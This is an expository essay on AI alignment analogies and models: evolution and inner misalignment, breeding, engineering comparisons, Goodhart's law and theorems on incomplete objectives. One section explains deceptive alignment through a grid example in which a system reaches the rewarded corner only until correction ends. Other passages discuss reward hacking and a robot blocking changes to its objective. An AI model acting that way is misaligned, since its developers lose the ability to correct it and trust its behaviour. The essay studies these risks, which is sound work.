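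The worry about AI is mostly about systems that pursue an incomplete objective well, as the bottle factory does. Ariane's software also had a bad specification, but its failure left it unable to do anything useful, like a cleaning robot stuck behind the sofa. When a system pursues an incomplete objective well, the problem is harder to notice because the system is succeeding by its own measure, and making it more capable increases the damage. None of these machines learned its aim, so they can't illustrate inner misalignment.

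### The network that learned the weather

The best-known story about a machine that learned the wrong thing is about tanks. In a version that Yudkowsky published in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half correctly. But the Pentagon complained that in its own tests the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

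The story of a program that was trained to spot tanks in photographs but learned to detect cloudy weather instead is probably untrue. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two well-known critics of AI, told a version in 1992 without naming a researcher or a report, and nobody seems to have found either since. Tellers disagree about how many photographs there were, which ones showed cloudy weather, and how anyone discovered the mistake. In 1964, Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall did describe a real system for recognising tanks in aerial photographs, but they reported no confusion with the weather. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin has recalled asking at a talk in the 1960s whether lighting might explain such a system's success. Perhaps his question turned into the anecdote as people repeated it.

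In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. This helped them predict the diagnosis, because pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than at others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

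Like the robot in the show flats, these networks had learned a pattern that matched the right answer only in training. A network that labels pictures doesn't pursue anything, though, so it is a looser analogy for goal misgeneralisation than the robot is. In the tank story, the fault could not show up in tests on photographs from the same collection, but it appeared as soon as the network was tested on new ones. People who tell the story to show that networks are untrustworthy rarely mention that an ordinary test caught the fault before the network was put to military use.

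### Rockets, bridges, computer security and reactors

Some researchers compare alignment with difficult engineering to argue that ordinary trials will not be enough. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky said that alignment was hard in the way rockets are, because extreme stress breaks things that work under normal conditions, and in the way space probes are, because nobody can reach one to repair it after launch. He also compared it with cryptography, where a designer must expect an intelligent search for flaws. He advised treating the problem like a "cryptographic rocket probe".

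Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* uses rockets for a different purpose, to defend abstract research on alignment. Its characters want to reach the Moon but have never heard of Newton's laws. Some assume they can point the rocket at the Moon and correct its course on the way. Others want to work out first how a cannonball could circle the Earth for ever, which sounds useless to anyone who just wants to go to the Moon. The dialogue says little about how likely a disaster is.

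Stuart Russell has remarked that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because not falling down is part of what they mean by a bridge. He wants AI researchers to think of safety in the same way. Bridge builders can build safely because they know how steel behaves and roughly what loads to expect, and they add a generous margin. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers are more like alchemists, who can get results without understanding why.

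A safety margin also helps less if something is searching for the weak point. Suppose a program fails on one input in a billion. Engineers who try a million random inputs have about one chance in a thousand of finding the fault, but an attacker who studies the code may find it in an afternoon and use it every day afterwards. This is why security experts don't trust a system just because it has worked well so far. An AI system can be in a similar position without an attacker, because training itself searches for whatever raises the score. Samuel's program could have found the useless constant score just by following its learning rule.

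Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear reactors to explain how little time people might have to respond. If each fission causes *k* more on average, the reaction grows whenever *k* is above 1. In a uranium-235 reactor, about 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed, often by several seconds. As long as *k* stays below about 1.0065, the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so operators have time to respond. Above that, power can multiply many times in less than a second. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the design of the control rods made the power rise further at first.

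These comparisons illustrate what would make alignment hard, but they aren't evidence that it is hard in these ways. Physicists can calculate the point at which a reactor becomes uncontrollable, but nobody can do this for an AI system or show that it has such a point. Space probes are hard to repair because they are millions of miles away, while developers can usually retrain a model in their own data centre. The comparison with probes therefore needs a separate argument that a very capable system could stop its developers from correcting it.

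The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that machine learning is a different sort of engineering from rocketry. A small change can destroy a rocket, but developers can make a network larger or combine several training tricks, and it usually still works. He also thought that security was a poor analogy, because a computer system has enemies and a model in training need not have any. Pope is right that a network's abilities usually survive such changes, but this doesn't show that its goals do too, since a network that has learned the wrong goal may also keep working very well.

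### The argument from ordinary testing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI needs comparisons of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adapt to it and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They think a system that takes orders as literally as the paperclip maximiser would never come to run the economy, because it would have to work reliably at less important tasks before anyone let it make important decisions. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

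This is a stronger version of Pinker's point about testing because it relies on the habits of whole institutions as well as the good sense of engineers. It also covers a system that understands its instructions but ignores them, since the robot fails the trial either way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but they regard this as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

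One of their own examples shows how slow the process can be. Epic, an American medical records software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases at their hospital while producing many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors tend to do after they suspect an infection. People did find the fault and Epic revised the tool, but only after hospitals had used it on patients for years.

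### Faults that show up late

Even a fair test may include too few trials to reveal a rare failure. If a system fails independently with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 1,000 trials without a failure, engineers can be fairly confident only that the system fails less than three times in 1,000. If people then use it a million times a day, it could fail nearly 3,000 times a day. Gradual deployment handles this well if each failure does little harm and somebody notices it, because the number of trials grows with the number of users.

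Some harms don't occur in any single trial. Refrigerator makers welcomed gases called CFCs around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Thomas Midgley, who invented them, demonstrated this by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle. No test in a kitchen could have shown that decades of worldwide use would damage the ozone layer. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987, but a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone there would not recover until about 2066.

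Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI has a more severe version of this problem, because alignment methods can be tested safely only on systems too weak to overpower us but must work the first time on a system that could. The argument holds if the transition between the two kinds of system is sharp and a failure after it would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the transition will be sharp. They expect people to keep control by limiting what any system may do, monitoring it, and adding circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong.

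In the market crash of 2010, for example, the price of the futures stopped falling after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. American markets had begun using trading halts in response to the crash of 1987. The pause worked partly because it was outside the selling algorithm, which had no way to avoid it and no reason to. Circuit breakers are much weaker protection against a system that can predict when they will trip and can better achieve its objective if they don't.

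## Natural selection and the goals of humans

Researchers usually use humans as a real example of how a trained system might come to pursue a goal nobody chose. Rockets and trading algorithms can't show this because they never acquire goals of their own.

Natural selection makes a gene more common if the gene helps its carriers, or relatives who share it, leave more surviving offspring than their rivals. Biologists call an organism's success by this measure its *inclusive fitness*. Selection produced people who enjoy sweet and fatty food, sex, status and the company of their children, because people with these tastes left more descendants in our ancestors' environment. It did not give people the goal of spreading their genes, which nobody could have had for most of history because nobody knew that genes existed.

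People have invented contraceptives, which allow sex without children, and sweeteners such as sucralose, which taste like sugar but provide almost no energy. In a passage from *The Moral Animal* that Econlib (2010) quotes, the journalist Robert Wright explains that selection got us to reproduce mainly by making us love sex and then love the babies that result, and that this faltered only when contraception arrived. But French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before modern contraceptives. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Econlib also cites, attributes small modern families to the pursuit of status. Selection gave us a desire for status too, so his explanation fits the analogy as well as Wright's does.

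Researchers apply this to AI by comparing selection with training, fitness with the specified objective, and human desires with the goals a trained system pursues. Wanting sex and wanting descendants lead to much the same behaviour until a change in the surroundings separates sex from reproduction. Contraception is such a change, and it corresponds to the house where dust gathers by the front door instead of under the window.

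Selection kept favouring genes that left more copies, yet the creatures it produced pursue other things. The fault in the wish tales is a badly worded wish, but selection has no intentions, so its objective could not misstate an intended goal. This makes humans a fairly pure example of inner misalignment, provided "evolution's objective" is read only as shorthand for which genes spread.

### Why learned goals might differ from rewarded ones

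Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to introduce their account of learned goals, and they ask when training will produce a system that pursues goals at all. A plant mostly runs on fixed responses that selection tuned in advance, while a person can work out what to do in a situation no ancestor ever met. Their paper includes a simple model of when it is advantageous to build a system that works things out for itself.

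The model measures effort in bits, and each bit halves the number of candidate behaviours. Suppose training has *P* bits to spend, and the world contains *N* situations that each need a different behaviour. Training can tune a response to each situation, or it can build a system that does *x* bits of searching whenever it meets one. If building that system costs *f*(*x*) bits, the best amount of searching is

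$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

Training must divide its tuning among all *N* situations, but the system can use its whole search in each one. Suppose *P* is 100 and *f*(*x*) is *x*² (an invented formula). With two situations, tuning alone provides 50 bits for each, and the best amount of searching raises this only to 50.5. With 20 situations, tuning alone provides 5 bits for each, and 10 bits of searching doubles that. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It gives a reason to expect planners in a varied world, but it doesn't predict what they will plan for.

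They then explain why a planner might pursue proxies. A creature that cared only about its genes would have to deduce everything else from that goal. A child like this would avoid stubbing its toe only after realising that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip this reasoning.

The goal also has to fit into the genome. Food and pain connect directly to the senses, so a few instructions can make a creature want one and avoid the other. An early human who wanted to spread genes would have needed an inborn concept of DNA, because nothing in the surroundings could have taught it. Selection and most training methods also work in small steps, each of which has to help immediately. A system is therefore likely to get good at pursuing proxies before it can use any knowledge of what they are for.

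These pressures only partly apply to AI. According to the paper, deep learning sets a network's parameters directly, with nothing like DNA in between, and an AI system may be able to read about its own objective. But networks also have limited computing time and improve gradually.

New knowledge, like new surroundings, can lead a system to pursue its learned goal in ways that no longer serve the rewarded one. One robot in the paper has the goal of filling its bag with dust, and it cleans floors until it discovers that the soil in a potted plant is easier to collect. Another has the goal of reducing the amount of stuff in the world. It cleans because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it picks up ceases to exist, and it will stop when it learns otherwise. According to the paper, the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous planners of this kind, and nobody knew whether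 later ones would.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares made the analogy central to their 2025 book, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the chapter warns readers against assuming that developers who keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way will end up with friendly AIs. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases their argument that knowing what process shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other surroundings. For example, someone who knew only how natural selection works would have struggled to foresee our taste for ice cream, sucralose and contraceptive sex, or the peacock's taste for an enormous bright tail.

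These examples show different things. Ice cream is an exaggerated form of the food our ancestors sought, and it still provides energy. Sucralose satisfies the taste for sugar without providing what made the taste useful. Peahens seem to prefer big tails, and males who have them leave more offspring, so the peacock's tail shows only that the results of selection are hard to foresee.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used Oreos and Doritos to explain why today's helpful AIs might not stay helpful. In our ancestors' environment, he said, a taste for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily. The small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became large when technology improved. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, he and Yudkowsky write that AIs might care about friendliness in the way humans care about genetic fitness. They expect such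 AIs to eventually invent something that is to friendliness what birth control is to fitness.

The book concludes that hardly anyone could foresee what a mature AI will want, and that its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it is trained. Human evolution can't support a claim about every training method. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point in his review. He thought evolution was a fine way to show a layperson that you don't automatically get what you trained for when conditions change, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is.

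### Genes and parameters

Matthew Barnett, who had argued in 2023 that GPT-4 made part of the values problem look easier, criticised the book with two colleagues from the AI company Mechanize. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that selection can change only an animal's genome, which contains nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusts every parameter. For each batch of examples, it calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the result, then adjusts them all to improve it. They compare selection to training an algorithm that then trains a network. Unexpected quirks in that network would be unsurprising, they argue, but would tell us little about a network that somebody trained directly.

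Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how little selection can use of what animals learn during their lives. The members of a generation go through many billions of steps of learning between them, and everything they learned is lost when they die. Selection only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls part of his account misleading about evolutionary history. Their dispute is mainly about whether AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did, but Pope's description also matters for goals, because if selection can't correct most of what an animal learns, it has only loose control over what the animal ends up wanting.

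Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection and gradient descent are very different, but they think the difference makes friendly AI less likely. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to the book, they put the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, which is too small to hold a complete guide to lying. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, and the simplest way to build a creature that looks like a friend may have been to build one that is a friend. A model trained by gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without friendship. They compare this to predicting what drunk people will say without becoming drunk.

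This reply might be right about friendship, although they admit that biologists are still exploring hypotheses about how it evolved. But it also weakens their own analogy. If gradient descent would produce different results from selection even in the same surroundings, we can infer less about the goals of networks from how human goals turned out. They advise using biological analogies with care.

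The objection from gradient descent is also incomplete. Gradient descent adjusts parameters directly, so it avoids the proxies that arise from working through a genome, but direct control adds no information about which goal was intended. A manufacturer could adjust every parameter of the window robot a million times in the same show flats without teaching it anything about front doors. The objection is strong only where the training data distinguish the intended goal from its rivals.

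Barnett and colleagues think that learning within a human lifetime is a closer parallel to training a neural network than natural selection is, because learning and training both act directly on the connections that determine behaviour. Someone who grows up in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too, which is a reasonable example of getting what you train for. But when the medieval Church condemned lending at interest, bankers learned to disguise the interest as a charge for exchanging currency. Children also start with inborn drives that a new network lacks, so the results of a child's upbringing are only a rough guide to what training will produce.

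### Whether systems want their rewards

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against assuming that a system trained with rewards will pursue reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose the reward alone over the pizza alone. In his view, rewards change the network, and what the changed network pursues is a separate question.

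Natural selection favored fitness, but people don't want fitness itself. Similarly, a robot rewarded with points for cleaning floors might care about clean floors and not at all about points. Its goal would differ from its specified objective, but this need not be a failure, and its owner would be delighted. People's indifference to fitness would likewise disappoint only someone who wanted fitness. The evolution analogy shows that a learned goal can differ from the rewarded one, but not whether the difference makes things worse for the designer.

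Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay covers only training methods that adjust behaviour without using a model of its consequences. A critic replied that people do use such a model, at least for important decisions, and that any AI worth worrying about would too. A system that can predict what leads to reward might pursue it. Human behaviour doesn't settle whether it would, because most people who know how rewarding heroin is avoid it, but some take it.

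### Whether humans have failed by evolution's measure

The human population has grown from a few million before farming to more than eight billion, so it is odd to call humans a failure at reproducing. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, argues that most people are at least partly aligned with natural selection, because they want there to be future people who resemble them. It suggests that if our ancestors had cared more about reproducing, they might have done less of the other things that led to industrial civilisation, and there might be fewer people today. A commenter objected that nobody could measure this.

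The size of the human population is weaker evidence than it seems, because selection favours genes that leave more copies than their rivals. If the number of everybody's descendants doubles, no human gene becomes more common relative to the others.

In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares look at what people do when they could reproduce more. Sperm banks have to pay donors, while people compete fiercely for places at top universities. Most tyrants didn't try to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling around the world. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that prevents all illness by replacing a child's DNA with different molecular machinery. They think parents would eventually accept it, which would show that people care about their children and not their genes.

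The last example is the weakest. As *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out, selection spreads inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. If DNA alone counted, organisms could do well by filling their cells with spare copies of it, and they don't. Children without DNA would still count as descendants if they could pass on their parents' traits, which the example leaves open.

The example of sperm banks is harder to dismiss, because a man who wanted above all to leave descendants would be eager to donate, and such men are very rare. One commenter on the critical essay concluded that humans reproduce far more than they would by chance but far less than they could, and that whether this counts as alignment is a matter of interpretation.

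Selection is still acting on humans, so it is also too early to give a final result. If a desire for children is partly heritable, it should spread over many generations, because people who have it will leave more descendants. AI developers can retrain a system in weeks, if they notice a problem and the system can't prevent the retraining.

### Breeding dogs

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeders are a better comparison for AI developers than natural selection is. In his view, the most important difference between natural selection and machine learning is that people can deliberately shape training. He wrote that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely be friendly and correctable throughout the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully and continuously, he thought it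 might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

| | Natural selection | Breeding | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Genes | Every parameter |
| Who decides what counts as success | Nobody | The breeder | The developer |
| Who chooses the surroundings | Nobody | Mostly the breeder | Mostly the developer |
| What happens to things learned along the way | Mostly lost, except through culture | Mostly lost | Training stores them in the network |

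Breeding can produce the character that breeders want. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in which he bred only the tamest silver foxes. Within ten generations, some of the foxes were wagging their tails and seeking human company. His original foxes came from fur farms where people had already been breeding foxes for decades, which may have made them easier to tame.

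Breeders also get traits they didn't intend. Chickens bred to grow fast have such large appetites that farmers have to ration the parent birds' food to keep them healthy and fertile. After the 2025 book appeared, a member of MIRI's staff replied to Christiano's comparison with similar examples. Pugs have trouble breathing because people bred them for flat faces. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for camouflage never acted against the colour. On this view, training will also leave oddities in whatever developers don't check. A dog breeder starts with an animal whose basic character is known, while a new network could turn into a much wider range of things.

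Another participant answered that this exaggerates how unpredictable networks are. Training tends to find simple patterns that fit the data, and networks trained on different data can end up with surprisingly similar internal representations. Developers can also specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which no breeder can do. He still thought advanced AI was very dangerous, but he saw the difficulty as knowing which examples would lead to the right behaviour. His opponents agreed that nobody knows this for a system much more capable than people.

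The comparison with dogs is also limited in a more basic way, because a dog doesn't know anyone is breeding it. Hubinger and colleagues describe what might happen if a trained system did know, using an example set on a small grid. Training rewards the system for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will have five attempts, and its developers can correct it only during the first two. If it goes to B on its first attempt, training will change its goal to A, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, nobody will correct it, and it can go to B on the other three. A system that understands this will therefore go to A until training is over.

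The paper calls this *deceptive alignment*. It requires a system to have a goal that extends beyond the next correction, to understand what training is selecting for, and to expect the threat of correction to end. Humans discovered natural selection by studying the world, and the paper suggests that an AI could learn about its training in the same way. Christiano's imaginary humans might also realise that somebody was breeding them for friendliness, so his analogy allows for deceptive alignment, unlike an analogy with real dogs.

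### How far one natural case goes

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the weakest version of the argument, that a process can select strongly for an outcome and still produce a creature that wants something else. Biology has other examples of a proxy failing in new surroundings. In Western Australia, male jewel beetles have tried to mate with discarded brown beer bottles, which resemble large females. The beetles probably aren't planning anything, so they are a looser parallel for a system that pursues goals. Because natural selection produced them too, they also add little evidence about gradient descent.

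Even if natural selection and training were the same kind of process, humans would be a single trial. One creature with the wrong goal barely rules out even a low failure rate, because a process that fails only 5% of the time could still produce that result in one trial. People also use the human example because its result is striking, so it isn't a random sample.

The philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* considers a different evolutionary argument, in which ruthless competition makes creatures selfish and hungry for power. That argument depends on whether AI systems face similar competition, but the contraception example could apply even to a system with no rivals.

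Some defenders say that the case for worry never rested on evolution. One of them, commenting on the critical essay, gave a more general argument that optimising a complicated system until it scores well doesn't reveal how it achieves the score, so we can't confidently predict what it will do in new conditions without studying it further. Humans are one piece of evidence for this, perhaps the central one. Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make predictions about existing AI systems, and complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour in current systems as weak evidence about those systems' motives. The complaint is fair if no observation of today's systems could count against the theory, but a well-aimed robot and the window robot would both behave well in familiar conditions.

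According to the critical essay, broad analogies may have been a reasonable basis for an estimate in 2005, when there was little else to go on. But researchers can now train a network, change its surroundings and see what it pursues. In the essay's view, still relying on the analogy with evolution would be like estimating the casualties of the war in Ukraine from the average of past wars.

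## Mathematical models of an incomplete objective

Midas, the insurance clerks and human beings each have many features, and nobody can remove one to see whether it mattered. In a mathematical model, researchers choose the features, state them as assumptions and prove what follows.

Stuart Russell made the best-known general claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on the website Edge. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be very bad if we care about one of those variables. He said this was essentially the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas.

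The claim needs a further premise, because a system gains nothing by changing a variable that doesn't affect its score. A vacuum robot's objective omits the colour of the curtains, for example, but the robot doesn't change their colour. A system will push a missing variable to an extreme only if this raises its score, usually because the missing variable and the included ones draw on the same limited resource, such as time, money or space.

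### Dividing 100 units

Suppose a system has 100 units of a resource to divide between *x*, which its objective counts, and *y*, which it doesn't. Its score is simply *x*. The people it works for care about both, and the true value of a division is

$$V = \ln x + \ln y, \qquad x + y = 100$$

With logarithms, each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and having almost none of something is terrible. The last column of the table uses square roots instead, which make a shortage less serious.

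| Counted (*x*) | Not counted (*y*) | ln *x* + ln *y* | √*x* + √*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 | 13.42 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 | 14.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 | 13.42 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 10.95 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 10.10 |

If the system starts with 20 units in *x*, moving more there helps at first, and value rises from 7.38 to 7.82 at an even split. After that, the score keeps rising while value falls. At (80, 20) people are back where they started, and at (99, 1) they are much worse off. Value falls without limit as *y* nears zero. Anyone who watched only the first 30 units move would have good evidence that the objective was sensible.

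How bad the extreme is depends on what people value. With square roots, value never falls below 10. If people valued every unit equally, so that *V* was *x* + *y*, every division would be worth 100 and the incomplete objective would do no harm.

Russell's claim is also less obvious if the objective asks for an ordinary amount of something instead of as much as possible. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a system that builds widgets. A system that wants as many widgets as possible gains by taking over the industry, but a system that wants 15 widgets seems to need only a normal factory. The post argues that it could still be dangerous. If *v* is the number of widgets and the system loses points for the squared distance from 15, its expected score is

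$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(v-15)^2\right] = -\operatorname{Var}(v) - \left(\mathbb{E}[v]-15\right)^2$$

The last term is zero for a normal factory that makes 15 widgets on average. But the system can still improve its score by making output more predictable, for example by controlling its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. The variance of the output limits this gain. If the variance is 4, perfect control improves the score by only 4 points, and a modest penalty for interfering with other things could outweigh that, provided somebody could define the penalty.

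### A theorem about what gets left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the 100-unit example. In its model, the world has *L* attributes, and a person wants more of each. She gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. A constraint limits which states of the world are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up some of what it allows. The robot changes the world gradually until its score reaches its maximum, or keeps raising the score forever.

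They first show that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still reduce one of those attributes slightly to increase one that the objective includes. This needn't be a disaster, as the square-root example shows.

The main theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective can cause unlimited loss. Suppose that, for any number *u*, the possible states that the person values at *u* or more don't stretch to infinity in any direction, so changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or valued below *u*. Suppose also that some attribute missing from the objective can fall low enough. Then optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes value below *u*, however low *u* is. The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient.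 It tends to hold if people get less and less from each extra unit of an attribute, or have to give up more and more to get it.

Their illustration is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the site's value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so the best possible site has 5 of each and a value of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the site ends up with about 7.1 of each, no diversity or well-being, and a value of 14.1. A site that started above 14.1 is worse off after optimising. Loss can be unlimited only if something can keep getting worse, but here value falls no further than 14.1 because the site gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero.

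Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. In one, the robot must leave everything its objective doesn't mention unchanged. Any rise in the score is then a real gain. But a robot that starts at (20, 80) could not raise its score, because all 100 units are in use and it may not take any from *y*. They also acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

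In the other remedy, the person regularly checks the world and gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. She needs to know each attribute's *sensitivity*, the value she gains per unit of the constraint that the attribute uses up. In the 100-unit example, this is 1/*x* for *x* and 1/*y* for *y*. At (20, 80) it is 0.05 for *x* and 0.0125 for *y*, so an objective that counts only *x* is right for the moment. At (50, 50) the two are equal, and she should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an objective made up of the most sensitive attributes produces real gains close to the current state.

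The proof requires the robot to waste nothing, to change the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and not to stop her from changing its objective. If the robot could be wasteful, it might destroy a huge amount of *y* to gain a tiny amount of *x*, and her only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

### Workers with measured and unmeasured tasks

Economists had studied a similar problem in employees thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many people earn a fixed wage even when their employer could measure their output. In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. If *t* is the list of efforts, *C*(*t*) what they cost him, μ(*t*) the results his employer can expect to measure and α the list of bonus rates, he chooses *t* to maximise

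$$\alpha^{\top}\mu(t) - C(t)$$

In the version of their model that Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study, an employee cares how much effort he makes in total but not how he divides it among tasks, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. They conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for any task that competes with it, and that sometimes there should be no bonus at all. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of the proposal feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

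This worker is less dangerous than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot because he dislikes effort and stops when a further bonus isn't worth it. An employer can also offer him a fixed wage, but only because he will do some useful work without a bonus. A network learns nothing from a reward that is the same whatever it does. A language model is somewhat closer to the worker, because it learns useful habits from text before any reward training.

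Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' model directly to AI. They suppose that the quality of a system's work has many aspects and that developers evaluate only some of them. The system divides a limited amount of effort according to these weights:

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if developers evaluate aspect } i\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if they don't} \end{cases}$$

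Here *w* is how much an aspect matters to the developers, and *r* is how much it counts in the evaluation. λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the developers' real aims, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the system never puts more effort into unevaluated aspects than the developers would want, and usually puts in less. This result is close to the assumption, since the model already gives more weight to whatever the developers evaluate. If λ is small, the shortfall may also be small.

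They also claim that a system will put too much effort into any aspect that the evaluation weights above its real importance. This doesn't follow, because effort is limited. If the evaluation greatly overweights a confident tone and slightly overweights accuracy, the system can put so much effort into tone that it puts too little into accuracy.

An AI agent that uses several tools can make mistakes in combining them, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If developers' spending on evaluation grows only in proportion to the number of tools, they will check a shrinking share of what could go wrong. However, this calculation gives equal weight to every aspect of quality, and most of the unchecked ones might hardly matter.

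### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four in 2018, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives short definitions of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which can be extended to all four:

- In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is only partly correlated with the goal, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
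- In *extremal* Goodhart, the usual relation breaks down at extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- In *causal* Goodhart, changing the measure doesn't change the goal, as when a coach gives his players thicker soles.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, people game the measure, as when candidates lie about their height.

The 100-unit example is closest to extremal Goodhart, because value rises with *x* up to 50 and then falls. "Embedded Agency" describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows how unreliable a measure is can discount it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because there may be little warning before a system leaves the range where the measure works.

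Even a simple measurement error can ruin a measure if the error is occasionally enormous. Suppose the scales in vacuum robots are usually wrong by a few grams, but one in a million reads a tonne. The robot with the highest reading out of ten is probably a good cleaner, but out of ten million it almost certainly has a faulty scale. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of strong optimisation depends critically on the *tail* of the error, meaning how likely very large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak if increasing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong if it harms the goal.

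Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a case in which the measure remains safe to optimise. They write the measure *M* as the goal *G* plus an error, and model optimisation by looking only at cases where *M* is above some high threshold *m*. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

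where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. If *a* is 4, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, about 80% of a very high score is real. Among the highest scorers, the measure becomes almost useless for telling who is best. The goal still keeps rising as the threshold does, which is why they call this case benign.

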